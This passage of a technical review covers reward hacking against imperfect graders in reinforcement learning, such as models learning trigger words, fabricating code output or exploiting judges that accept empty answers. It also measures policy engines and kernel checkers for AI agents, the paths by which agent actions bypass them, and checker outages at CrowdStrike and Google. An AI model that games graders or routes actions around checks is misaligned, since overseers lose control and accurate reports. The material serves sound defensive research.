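For example, suppose α is 20% and β is 10%, so *J* is 0.7. If half of a large group of answers are correct, the average reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. Correct answers score 0.8 on average, so their advantage is 0.35 above the group average. With a perfect grader, they would score 1 and the group would average 0.5, giving them an advantage of 0.5. The imperfect grader therefore moves the model in the right direction, but with a signal 70% as strong.

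If *J* is zero, correct and wrong answers pass equally often and the model learns nothing useful, while a negative *J* means training favours wrong answers. On the MATH-500 figures above, *J* is about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the judge. If the judge's errors were random, its lower *J* would only slow training.

Experiments with artificial random errors mostly agree with the formula. In a study by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, a Qwen model trained with correct rewards improved from 4.8% to 75.9% on MATH-500. When the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes *J* 0.2, the model still reached 72.0%. When they reversed 50%, which makes *J* zero, it didn't learn.

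But *J* alone doesn't determine how well training works. A Llama model in the same study collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, although *J* was still 0.4. The mix of errors also matters. When Rad and colleagues trained models on programming tasks with *J* fixed at 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards. Slower learning also produces a worse model if the developer stops training after a fixed number of steps.

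A developer who knows both rates can correct each reward by subtracting β and dividing the result by *J*. In the worked example, a pass becomes (1 − 0.1) / 0.7 ≈ 1.29 and a failure becomes (0 − 0.1) / 0.7 ≈ −0.14. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong answers average 0, as they would with a perfect grader, but individual rewards vary more, especially when *J* is small.

Cai and colleagues also devised a correction that needs only α, which they estimated during training by sending some rejected answers to a second grader. This correction raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 41.1% to 43.1%. Both corrections assume that the grader's errors don't depend on how the answer is written. Cai and colleagues show that if they do, an extra term remains that reflects how strongly the errors correlate with features the model can change.

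### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested what happens when a grader's errors do depend on the answer. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task for which a perfect grader is easy to write, so they could track the models' true accuracy throughout. They introduced one fault at a time into that grader. With the perfect grader, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

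One fault made the grader accept any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was one that models often use before writing code, Gupta and Joshi report that true accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the perfect grader. The model ended up worse at arithmetic than before training. When the word was a polite opening instead, accuracy reached 64.3% and stopped improving.

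The results differed because each word led the model to continue its answer differently. In the first case, it learned to write code it couldn't run and then invent the output. In the second, it wrote the opening word and mostly continued with correct arithmetic. Its accuracy stopped rising because nearly every answer, right or wrong, now earned the reward.

Egashira and colleagues measured this with what they call *conditional advantage*. They calculated how much better or worse each answer containing the trigger truly was than the others in its group, then averaged the results. Triggers that were common at the start and had a negative average led to collapse. Those with a positive average usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average tended to disappear, because the model received most of its rewards for answers without them.

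This explains why *J* is a poor guide here. Suppose a trigger appears in 5% of wrong answers and the grader otherwise makes no errors. Before training, β is 5% and *J* is 0.95, which looks excellent. But a wrong answer with the trigger gets the same reward as a correct answer. If the model learns to include the trigger every time, β rises to 100% and *J* falls to zero, even though the grader has not changed.

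A grader that makes fewer errors before training can still produce a worse model. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues used a grader that accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, above or below. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer and the model had stopped improving. They then tried a grader that accepted errors on only one side of the correct answer. It made fewer false acceptances at the start but produced a worse model, probably because it rewarded the model for consistently erring in that direction.

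Systematic false rejections did less damage. A grader that rejected every answer written in English initially gave almost no rewards. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than it would have otherwise. A model can usually avoid false rejections by changing how it presents a correct answer, but if the grader rejects every answer on some topic, the model learns nothing about that topic.

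### Gaps in real tests

Egashira and colleagues chose the faults they studied, so their results don't show how often a real grader has faults like these. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied errors already present in MBPP, a collection of short programming tasks with about three tests each. A related project supplies about a hundred extra tests per task. Zhang trained copies of the same model on 250 tasks, rewarding some copies for passing the original tests and others for passing the extra ones. Everything else was the same, and Zhang registered the main analysis before collecting the data.

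The weaker tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on tasks that neither group had trained on, the models trained with the stronger tests were only 0.20 points better. The 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the largest loss that Zhang had set in advance as acceptable. Both groups improved on the original model. The weaker tests therefore made training look more successful than it was, but did little measurable harm to the resulting models.

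Zhang examined 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed bugs in about 48% of them. The share of such programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes, so the model had apparently not learned to look for gaps in the tests.

One likely reason is that each gap rewarded a particular wrong program for a particular task, whereas Egashira and colleagues' trigger words worked on every problem. Another may be that Zhang's models were very small by current standards, with between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and trained for only 400 steps. A more capable model might notice that a program can pass by recognising the test inputs, which would work on many tasks.

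### Is an imperfect grader good enough?

Plesner and colleagues stated their conclusion in the title of a 2026 paper, *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*. According to Gupta and Joshi, Plesner's team reversed the rewards for up to 15% of the groups of answers, and its best scores stayed within two points of normal. Zhu and Kang reached the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In their experiments, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

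The two papers studied different errors. Plesner and colleagues reversed rewards at random, so the errors favoured no particular answer and tended to cancel out. Zhu and Kang took their wrong reference answers from the model's own mistakes, so the grader rewarded mistakes the model was already inclined to make every time the same question came up. Cai and colleagues' α-only correction failed on errors of this kind even with the true error rates.

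Neither paper tested a trigger that works on every problem, and the evidence of collapse is strongest for such triggers. Some of that evidence comes from faults that nobody planted. In a study by Li and colleagues, models trained against a model judge on mathematics problems collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because they discovered that the judge accepted empty answers. So the claim in Plesner and colleagues' title is reasonable for random errors at moderate rates, but it gives no support to someone who has measured a low β on ordinary answers and doesn't know whether the remaining errors are exploitable.

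All these conclusions rest on a narrow set of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The review found no training studies of graders for long tasks in which agents use tools. A weak model may fail to exploit a grader because it never produces the output that triggers the grader's error, so results from small models could understate the danger for larger ones.

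Qwen models can also improve for reasons unrelated to the grader. In one study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but some suspect that Qwen had already seen the benchmark. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A rising score for a Qwen model on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the grader worked.

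### Testing the grader first

Developers can look for exploitable errors in graders before spending money on training. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied fuzzing to graders for mathematics, programs and tool calls (the structured requests an agent sends to software). Ray wrote deliberately faulty graders and stricter versions of them, then gave both the same generated answers. The faulty graders accepted between 56% and 87% of the wrong answers, while the stricter ones accepted none.

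The zero isn't surprising, since Ray designed the strict graders to catch the kinds of mistake that the generator produced. The intermediate steps are more useful, because they show which repairs mattered most. For tool calls, Ray added one check at a time:

| Check added | Wrong calls accepted, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| The right tool is named | 374 |
| The values are correct | 187 |
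| There are no extra fields | 124 |
| No field appears twice | 62 |
| The answer contains only the call | 0 |

A grader that checks only the format, like the first one, misses most errors. Ray also found that, in 94 of 100 trials on mathematics, a simple search that saw only the rewards needed at most two attempts to find a wrong answer that a faulty grader accepted. The search chose from a fixed list of templates, which made its task much easier than a language model's.

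When Ray ran existing open-source checkers on some of the same cases, one called jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls. It had failed to parse every one, so the test didn't measure how well its rules work. Fuzzing reports need to count parsing failures separately, for the same reason that Xin separated crashes from rejections.

Another way to test a grader is to damage a correct answer and see whether the grader still accepts it. Rajan did this with the correct outputs for 40 scientific computing tasks, for example by scaling numbers, shuffling rows or cutting off the end. The graders for 35 of the tasks accepted none of the clearly wrong versions, but the other five had gaps. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it accepted outputs in which other values were missing. An AI agent also had an hour per task to attack the graders. It finished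 its attempt on four of the five faulty graders and failed each time. The two methods complement each other, because the agent looked for shortcuts while the altered outputs exposed loose tolerances and fields that the graders never read.

Another check takes fewer resources and uses the model before it is trained. Zhang sampled 16 of this model's answers per task and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. This count predicted quite well which tasks would later reward suspicious programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of those rewards. The method needs a stronger set of tests, which developers could also use for training unless it is too slow.

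AI models can write the missing tests, but those tests need checking too. In Rajan's study, 61.9% of the model-written tests that gave a clear result rejected the project's own correct fix. Adding them would have replaced false acceptances with false rejections. When Rajan had a model judge whether new tests had repaired eight faulty tasks, it approved seven, but running the tests confirmed only one. An easy remedy is to keep a new test only if the correct solution passes it and the known wrong one fails it.

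Rajan's own tools also failed open at first. One script applied the parts of a patch that fit, dropped the rest and ran the tests without reporting an error. Rajan changed it to stop whenever a patch didn't apply in full.

### Repairs and audits during training

Developers can harden a judge by training it to reject answers that have fooled it. Li and colleagues did this with short phrases they found by searching for weaknesses in their judge. Gupta and Joshi report that the average number of false acceptances during a training run fell from 655 to 42, and that none of the eight runs that had previously collapsed did so again. But another search found new phrases that the hardened judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time, so developers would need to repeat the search after each round of hardening. The result comes from a single pairing of model and judge.

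Another option is to use an accurate but expensive grader for some of the training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect grader once every ten steps largely prevented the plateaus. To prevent collapse, they needed it every second step, which would save only half the cost. Even then, the model often kept producing the trigger, but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

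Developers can't determine from the training record alone whether they need such measures. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for graders that accept every correct answer. Consider two situations with the same model, problems and grader, where the only difference is whether some of the accepted answers are wrong. The rewards are identical, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. No program that sees only this record can distinguish the two situations, however long the record is.

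A rising reward can hide a loss of accuracy. Suppose the grader accepts 60% of answers at the start and 10% of those are wrong, so 54% of all answers are both accepted and correct. Later it accepts 90%, but half of those are wrong. The reward has risen by 30 points, while true accuracy has fallen from 54% to 45%.

Developers can detect this only with information from outside the grader, such as a person or a more reliable program that checks a sample of accepted answers. The sample has to come from the model being trained, because its answers change during training. In one study, as models' answers improved, the share of wrong answers that a judge caught fell from 68% to 17%. The study didn't involve training, and the judge had no reference answers, so a matcher with a good answer key may not get worse in the same way. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own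 answers at the start and end of training, and reporting true accuracy alongside the reward.

Audits can also guide training. Moya and colleagues used the labels from a partial audit to push the model away from errors the checker had accepted and towards correct answers. In their experiment with a language model, accuracy had been falling while the reward rose, and the correction reversed the fall. The correction works only if it is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the faulty rewards, so a developer who audits very few answers may discover the problem but be unable to correct it this way.

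## Measurements of policy engines: right decisions, and actions that never reach them

Graders and proof checkers judge finished work, so a person can still look at it before using it. A policy engine has to decide while an AI agent waits, and some of the actions it approves are irreversible. The engine's owner needs to know how often it decides correctly and how many of the agent's actions reach it.

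### How an engine reaches a verdict

The gateway in the deletion example intercepts each request, gathers the facts the rules refer to, gets the engine's decision, then applies and logs it. The facts can include the agent's identity, its earlier actions, and a record's category.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write their rules in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. In that style, the company with the housekeeping agent could protect its customer records with one rule:

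```
Deny(a) :- Deletes(a, r), not Category(r, "export").
```

The rule denies action *a* if *a* deletes some record *r* that the catalogue doesn't list as an export. Datalog treats a fact as false if nobody has supplied it and no rule derives it. Suppose a second rule allows the agent to delete records from the store. As in Cedar, a denial overrides a permission, so the engine reaches these verdicts:

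| Record | Category in the catalogue | Does the rule deny the deletion? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | export | No | Allowed |
| 502 | customer | Yes | Blocked |
| 503 | none | Yes | Blocked |

If the agent asks to delete all three records in one request, the engine blocks the whole request because one unsuitable record is enough for a denial.

The wording matters because the company's original rule, which forbade deleting records marked "customer", would not block the deletion of record 503. The company can get the same protection in Cedar by writing the category "export" into the "permit" rule. A missing category would then disable the permission instead of the prohibition, and Cedar would deny the request unless another rule permitted it.

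Palumbo and colleagues, like David and colleagues, have to assume that something intercepts each action in time and that the facts the engine uses are correct. If an employee has mislabelled a customer record as an export, the agent will still delete the record even if the engine evaluates the rule perfectly.

The engine must also be using the current rules. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway that shows administrators both the saved version of the rules and the version in force. If an update fails to load, the gateway keeps the last working version. An engine refuses to handle requests if its first set of rules fails to compile. Keeping the old rules avoids an outage, but a rule written in response to an incident has no effect until somebody notices that the two versions differ.

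### Does the engine decide correctly?

The simplest test uses cases whose correct verdicts are already published. Kubernetes, a system for running software across a cluster of machines, has *admission rules* that can refuse a change to the cluster before it takes effect. *Brain API* (2026) tested a prototype engine on published cases that the engine could express, and it matched all 42 verdicts, 19 admissions and 23 refusals. The split matters because an engine that admitted everything would still score 45%. Even if the 23 refusals were a random sample, a perfect score on them would be compatible with a β of about 12%.

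In the same project, the researchers then turned to Cedar, whose example policies come without expected verdicts. They obtained verdicts by running Cedar's own command-line program, so any wrong verdict caused by a fault that the differential testing of Cedar had missed would have been treated as correct.

The exercise also showed that the researchers had wrongly designed the prototype around a single default for actions that no rule covers. Kubernetes admits a change unless a rule refuses it, whereas Cedar denies a request unless a rule permits it. If someone forgets to write a rule, Kubernetes lets the action through and Cedar blocks it. An engine that serves both has to support both defaults.

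These tests assume that a request states what it will do. A request to delete record 501 does, but an agent can also write and run its own programs, and the command that starts a program may reveal little about its effects. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) tested their company's gate, which classifies commands by matching patterns in their text, on commands rewritten without changing their effects. The gate's accuracy averaged 52% across eight kinds of rewriting. It classified 75% of all cases correctly, but the test set contained more cases of the kinds it handled well.

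The gate's main weakness is that it judges each command separately, so it misses effects that depend on several commands together. Taneja and Weber think the remedy is to parse the command language properly and keep track of earlier commands.

### Tether's proofs and tests

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) take a different approach and observe what a command does. Their engine, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system and holds back its network requests, much as Hempel and colleagues' monitor delays doubtful effects. It records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy permits all the actions, the engine makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

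Tether also keeps sensitivity labels on files and copies each label along with the file's contents. Suppose an agent uploads a public status report, and Tether allows it. If the agent then copies the company's confidential inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again, Tether refuses, because the report now has the inventory's "sensitive" label. The label would survive any number of intermediate copies.

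Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove several general facts about their policy language, including that adding a permissive rule can't override a denial and that the order of the rules makes no difference. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy they used in their tests, for sequences of actions of any length. One is that if the agent starts without secret data, data labelled "secret" never enters the material its model works from.

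These proofs concern the 11 abstract actions. They apply to a real command only if Tether translates the command's system calls faithfully, and no proof covers that translation. The trusted base also includes the operating system, the file-system layer, the network proxy, and Lean's compiler and runtime. A single Lean definition serves as both the specification and the running policy, which avoids Cedar's problem of keeping two versions in agreement. Sistla and colleagues suggest that anyone who needs more speed could add a separate compiled engine and check it against the Lean definition, as Cedar's developers do with theirs.

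The researchers tested the translation by fuzzing. They generated workflows whose correct translation they knew, carried out each step by a randomly chosen method, and compared Tether's verdicts and labels with the expected ones. They also asked an AI model to attack the system on ten tasks. Both tests exposed gaps in the tracing, and as the researchers repaired them, the attack success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions.

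Finally, they replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model reviews proposed commands:

| Checker | Attacks missed (β) | Harmless runs stopped (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 0 of 344 (0%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 29 of 344 (8.4%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 37 of 344 (10.8%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

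The comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. By the researchers' count, 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make, such as whether a change to a program the agent has permission to edit is harmful. The researchers also refined the policy using benchmark traces, so it may do less well on new tasks.

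The α of 4.7% may overstate Tether's mistakes. In 57 of the 74 harmless runs that it stopped, the agent had edited protected files or contacted outside hosts when the task didn't call for it, and the researchers consider those refusals correct. In the other 17, the agent ran commands that opened sensitive files, sometimes only because they were searching the whole disk. Tether can't detect whether such a command used a file's contents, so it treats the contents as read by the agent.

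### Effects on violations and on the agent's task

Stopping a forbidden action doesn't ensure that the agent then does the right thing. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied both outcomes in a simulation of airline customer service. The tools carried out any well-formed request, and only the agent's written instructions contained the airline's policy. In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

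The researchers added four checks that read the database before each change. They covered eligibility for cancellation, baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and whether the agent had read a record before altering it. When a check refused a request, it returned a reason to the agent, which could then try something else. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 50 tasks:

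| Measure | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, five per task | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) |
| Successful attempts in a repeat, 15 per task | 231 of 750 (30.8%) | 323 of 750 (43.1%) |
| Tasks solved on all of the first five attempts | 8.0% | 26.0% |

In the first experiment, the checks refused 132 requests, spread over 83 of the 250 attempts. Each refusal kept a change out of the database, but the study gives no before-and-after rate of violations, and some of the refusals were wrong. Reddy and colleagues audited refusals from several runs by comparing them with a correct solution to each task. The audit included a fifth check, which they had left out of the main experiment:

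| Check | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility for cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Record read before change | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage charges | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Basic economy fares | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

Although 80% of all refusals were correct, the baggage check was nearly always wrong. The cancellation check accounted for almost all of the improvement and was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. β can't be calculated from these percentages, because they leave out forbidden requests that the checks let through. The checks were also fail-open.

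The benefit of adding checks depended on which requests the tools already rejected. In a retail simulation, the tools already rejected many forbidden requests, and the success rate went from 62.5% without the checks to 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the fall came from a coding error that blocked valid retries. On the airline tasks, a stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with checks, but the researchers ran that experiment only once and call the result suggestive.

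Ray found that blocking an agent can lead it to attempt new violations. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, the agent often recovered after a refusal, perhaps partly because each refusal came with a reason. But on one task it kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Reddy and colleagues wrote the checks with these tasks in mind, so new tasks would be a fairer test.

### Does the action reach the engine?

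None of these error rates covers an action that the engine never receives. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, measured this gap. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, in nine families that include calls to tool servers, work inside the agent's own software, programs that the agent starts and tasks that it delegates. They then worked out what a checker could cover from each of eight placements. Counting the entries in their analysis gives these totals:

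| Placement | Paths checked | Paths blocked outright | Paths that depend on the installation | Paths unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gateway | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tools also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The agent software's own permission system | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Permission system plus gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
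| Policy engine inside the agent's software | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding a gateway to the permission system doesn't increase the number of paths checked, because the permission system already covers the one path that the gateway checks. Five paths bypass every checker placed outside the kernel, even when those checkers are combined. When Toyoda and colleagues classified existing products, mostly from documentation and source code, gateways formed the largest group and kernel-level checkers were rare.

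Counting paths, however, doesn't measure the share of an agent's actions that are checked. If an agent sends 95% of its actions through one tool server, a gateway there checks 95% of the actions but only one path in 15. An agent trying to avoid the engine would use the other paths. The list may also be missing some paths. The researchers compiled it through discussion with AI models and don't claim to have proved it complete.

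### What the kernel's records showed

To test their predictions, Toyoda and colleagues set up all eight placements and ran the same 15 test actions on each. These actions exercised only four of the 15 paths. A script replaced the language model, so the actions did not vary between runs.

The researchers used a separate sensor to record activity in the operating system's kernel, rather than relying on a checker's own log. They then matched the sensor's records with the checker's decisions. If an action took effect without a matching decision, they counted it as a bypass. They accepted a refusal as genuine only if they could confirm from the kernel records that the action hadn't happened.

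With the permission system and a gateway together, the checkers decided on all seven tool calls, and the other eight actions took effect unchecked. This matched the predictions, as did the results for the other placements outside the kernel, as far as the four paths could show. A second agent program gave the same counts with a gateway, which suggests that placement mattered more than the particular agent.

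The kernel-level checker, a research system called ActPlane, could in principle check all four paths in the test, but it checked only seven actions, refusing one of them, and missed eight: all seven tool calls and one network action. A kernel-level checker receives only the events its developers have connected it to, and ActPlane wasn't connected to the events these eight actions produced. The remedy is to add the missing connections and repeat the measurement.

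Each arrangement missed eight of the 15 actions, but only the one network action was missed by both, so running them together should have covered 14. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining layers this way, although they didn't test this combination.

The results for the other 11 paths rest on analysis alone. An action counted as "checked" if it crossed an enforcement point, even if a badly written rule approved it, and most of the checked actions in these tests were approved. The kernel's records also don't identify the tool call that caused an event, so the researchers had to infer it from the file or address involved.

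### Seeing more actions or understanding them

A kernel-level checker can observe more paths than a gateway, but it has less information about each action. When the housekeeping agent asks to delete records 501 to 520, the gateway receives the tool's name and the record numbers, and it can look up each record's category. The kernel's logs show only that some process sent data to the database server. They don't include the record numbers or identify the agent's session, and they also contain activity by unrelated programs. The checker can't evaluate the rule about exports with that information.

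The kernel or the network can still enforce the cruder rule that the agent's processes may connect to the database only through the gateway. Enforcing this rule doesn't require interpreting requests. The gateway can then apply the detailed rule to every deletion, because the other paths are closed. The table of placements therefore counts blocked paths separately from unchecked ones.

Tether tries to infer what an action means from low-level events, and its mistakes include the 17 harmless runs it stopped for reading sensitive files. It also has no model of what a database query does. Sistla and colleagues found that stricter rules, which refuse background processes and database connections outright, could intercept a further 36.3% of runs in one benchmark and 71.5% in the other. Those rules would also stop legitimate uses and prevent the housekeeping agent from doing its job at all.

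Checking an agent's instructions does not replace checking its actions. Taneja and Weber had an agent follow 39 published "skills", which are packages of written instructions. Of the 144 commands it ran, only two appeared word for word in the instructions, and 34.7% had a type of effect not found in any of the instructions' code samples. The experiment used a single agent, so the percentages may differ for others. In this experiment, though, a scanner that approved the instructions would not have examined the exact text of most of the commands.

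### Surveys of rules and settings

The placements in these experiments worked as their designers intended. In practice, a rule may be missing, too loose or inactive. The surveys are large, but most do not measure how often policy engines fail.

*An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) examined 399 GitHub projects that used at least one of nine policy tools. The most common tool, Open Policy Agent, appeared in 29% of the projects, and Cedar appeared in 4%. The researchers classified a sample of 373 policy files by purpose and found that 65.4% dealt with security and 21.3% with compliance.

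These figures describe what people write rules for, not whether the rules were correct or whether any engine enforced them. Documentation, tutorials and demonstrations made up 37% of the projects, while 17% automated the running of software systems and 12% were applications. Many of the projects were therefore examples for other people to copy, and a weak default in one could spread to working systems.

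*RegoMender* (2026) collected real corrections to policy code from 2,847 GitHub projects that maintain rules for Open Policy Agent, to test automatic repair. It found that fixing one fault can expose another that the first had hidden. The corrections can't give an error rate without a count of the rules that were already right.

The clearest evidence for Kubernetes concerns settings that stop an admission rule from blocking anything. Kyverno, a widely used Kubernetes policy engine, refuses a forbidden change in "enforce" mode. *SPIKE*, a work ticket in a US military code repository, explains that in "audit" mode Kyverno allows the change and records the violation in a report. A rule left in audit mode after a trial therefore blocks nothing, as with AWS's log-only mode.

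One rule in Kyverno's *All Policies*, a library of ready-made examples, checks who has permission to alter the connections between Kubernetes and its admission checkers. Anyone with that permission may be able to disable the checkers. The rule is published in audit mode, so an administrator who copies it unchanged will receive a report, but the rule won't block the permission until the administrator changes the mode after trying the rule out.

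A checker in enforce mode can also fail open. The first threat listed in ControlPlane and CNCF's *Kyverno End User Threat Model Report 2026* (2026) is a setting that makes Kubernetes ignore a failure of the admission checker and accept the change. The remedy is to fail closed for changes that could do serious harm, and to make the checker reliable enough that failing closed doesn't halt ordinary work.

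Two other studies counted the configuration mistakes that such rules are supposed to catch. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) combined the results of several scanning tools and found 14,375 distinct misconfigurations, few of them of high severity. *Inside Job* (2025) found at least one network misconfiguration in every application in two of its datasets, with averages of 3.35 and 4.44 per application. Among the most common were missing network policies, which specify the parts of a system that may connect to each other. Some applications had policies that were off by default, and others had policies too loose to block the connections they were meant to stop.

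Neither study gives the share of admission rules in live clusters that are wrong or inactive, and their counts depend on which settings the scanning tools flag as mistakes. The studies suggest that people often leave protective settings incomplete, so an assessor should inspect the configuration in force instead of assuming it matches the written policy.

### From a correct engine to a justified claim

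Even if the company's engine evaluated every rule perfectly (β = 0), 8 of the 15 actions (53%) in Toyoda and colleagues' test of the permission system with a gateway would still have taken effect without a decision. Neither better rules nor a proof about the engine would have reduced that number. The 15 actions aren't a sample of what real agents do, so 53% isn't an estimate for the company.

The engine's log therefore supports only the claim that the gateway approved no deletion unless the catalogue listed every record in the request as an export. To conclude that the agent deleted no customer record, the company also needs evidence that the catalogue was right when the deletion ran and that the agent had no other way into the store.

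The second kind of evidence is hard to obtain by listing every path out of the agent's software, because the list may be incomplete. If the database accepts requests only from the gateway, as the tool servers in *Mandato* do, it also refuses requests that the agent sends by an unlisted path. The company then has one barrier to test, and the engine's correct decisions apply to every deletion the agent can make.

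## Incident reports from checkers in service

Some faults in a checker are discovered only after people have started relying on it. The organisation that ran the checker usually writes the incident report, and it has the best records but also a reputation to protect. A useful report covers what people relied on the checker to establish, which condition failed, why earlier tests missed the fault, and what the operator changed.

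### CrowdStrike: a wrong description of the input

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor monitors customers' computers for attacks and runs partly in the Windows kernel. The company can send it new detection rules without changing the sensor's code. A program called the Content Validator checks each rule file before release, and CrowdStrike relied on that check as evidence that sensors could process the file. On 19 July 2024 the validator accepted a file that crashed more than 8 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate.

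CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two numbers:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a type of rule for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definitions file listed 21 inputs for this type, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The first rules of this type accepted anything as the 21st input, so the sensor never had to look it up.
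3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required the 21st input to match a particular pattern.
4. The validator compared the new rules with the definitions file, which listed 21 inputs, and accepted them.
5. When Windows next reported activity of this kind, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. The code had no check against reading past the end of the list. The sensor treated whatever it found there as a memory address, the address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

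The validator compared the rules correctly with the definitions file, but the file was wrong about the sensor. CrowdStrike nevertheless calls the failure a logic error in the validator. The file was part of the trusted base, like the catalogue in the deletion example, and no check compared it with the sensor's code.

CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule several times, but the tests never used the faulty part. Its automated tests used a fixed set of 12 cases, and every rule in them accepted anything in the 21st field. The stress test used a rule that matched any value. Several releases to customers then went well because those rules also left the 21st field open. Microsoft's certification programme also missed the fault, because it ran the sensor with the rule files that existed at the time and couldn't have covered a file written in July.

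CrowdStrike's build tools now check that the number of inputs in the definitions matches the code, and the sensor checks that a value exists before reading it. The automated tests put a specific pattern in every field. CrowdStrike also tests each new set of rules in the part of the sensor that interprets them, instead of relying on the validator alone. It releases new rules to a small group of machines first, and customers can choose when to receive them. The checks and tests mostly prevent this fault and similar ones. The staged release also limits the damage from faults nobody has thought of, although the first group of machines would still crash.

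### Google Cloud: a policy engine that crashed

In June 2025, new data also triggered a hidden fault in Service Control, Google Cloud's policy engine, which checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's usage limits, or quota. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from Ventrata, a company that depends on Google Cloud, reproduces Google's full incident report.

On 29 May, Google added extra quota checks to Service Control, but the new code couldn't handle a blank field. On 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the policy, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Customers' requests returned errors, so the system in effect failed closed.

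Google posted its first notice to customers about an hour after the crashes began, because the same outage had taken down its public status page. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

Google had released the new code one region at a time, but this didn't limit the damage because the faulty part ran only when a policy used the new feature, and no policy did during the rollout. The policy that later used it spread everywhere at once. Google hadn't put the code behind a feature flag, a switch that enables new code for a few projects at a time. According to Google, a flag would have exposed the fault before it reached customers.

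Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes. One large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover, because many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they all needed.

Google promised to put changes to critical programs behind flags, roll out global data gradually, stagger restarts, and keep its monitoring and customer notices working during an outage. It also said it would split Service Control into separate modules that fail open, so requests can still go through when one check breaks.

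### The cost of failing open and of failing closed

While a checker is down, a fail-closed system has an α of 100% and a fail-open system has a β of 100%. Suppose 100,000 requests arrive during an outage, and a working checker would have refused ten of them. Failing closed stops 99,990 legitimate requests, while failing open lets through ten bad ones.

If those ten requests only exceed a quota, Google gives away a little computing power, and failing open is clearly better. If they come from someone with no right to read a customer's files, allowing them could easily do more harm than a short outage. Google doesn't say in its report which checks will fail open, but with separate modules it could let quota checks fail open and have authorisation checks fail closed.

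The example also assumes that the outage doesn't affect who sends requests. If an attacker can make the checker crash, failing open lets the attacker bypass it, and the number of bad requests may be far higher than ten, while failing closed lets the attacker shut down the service. Operators of systems that face attackers therefore need to prevent the crash, whether the checker fails open or closed.

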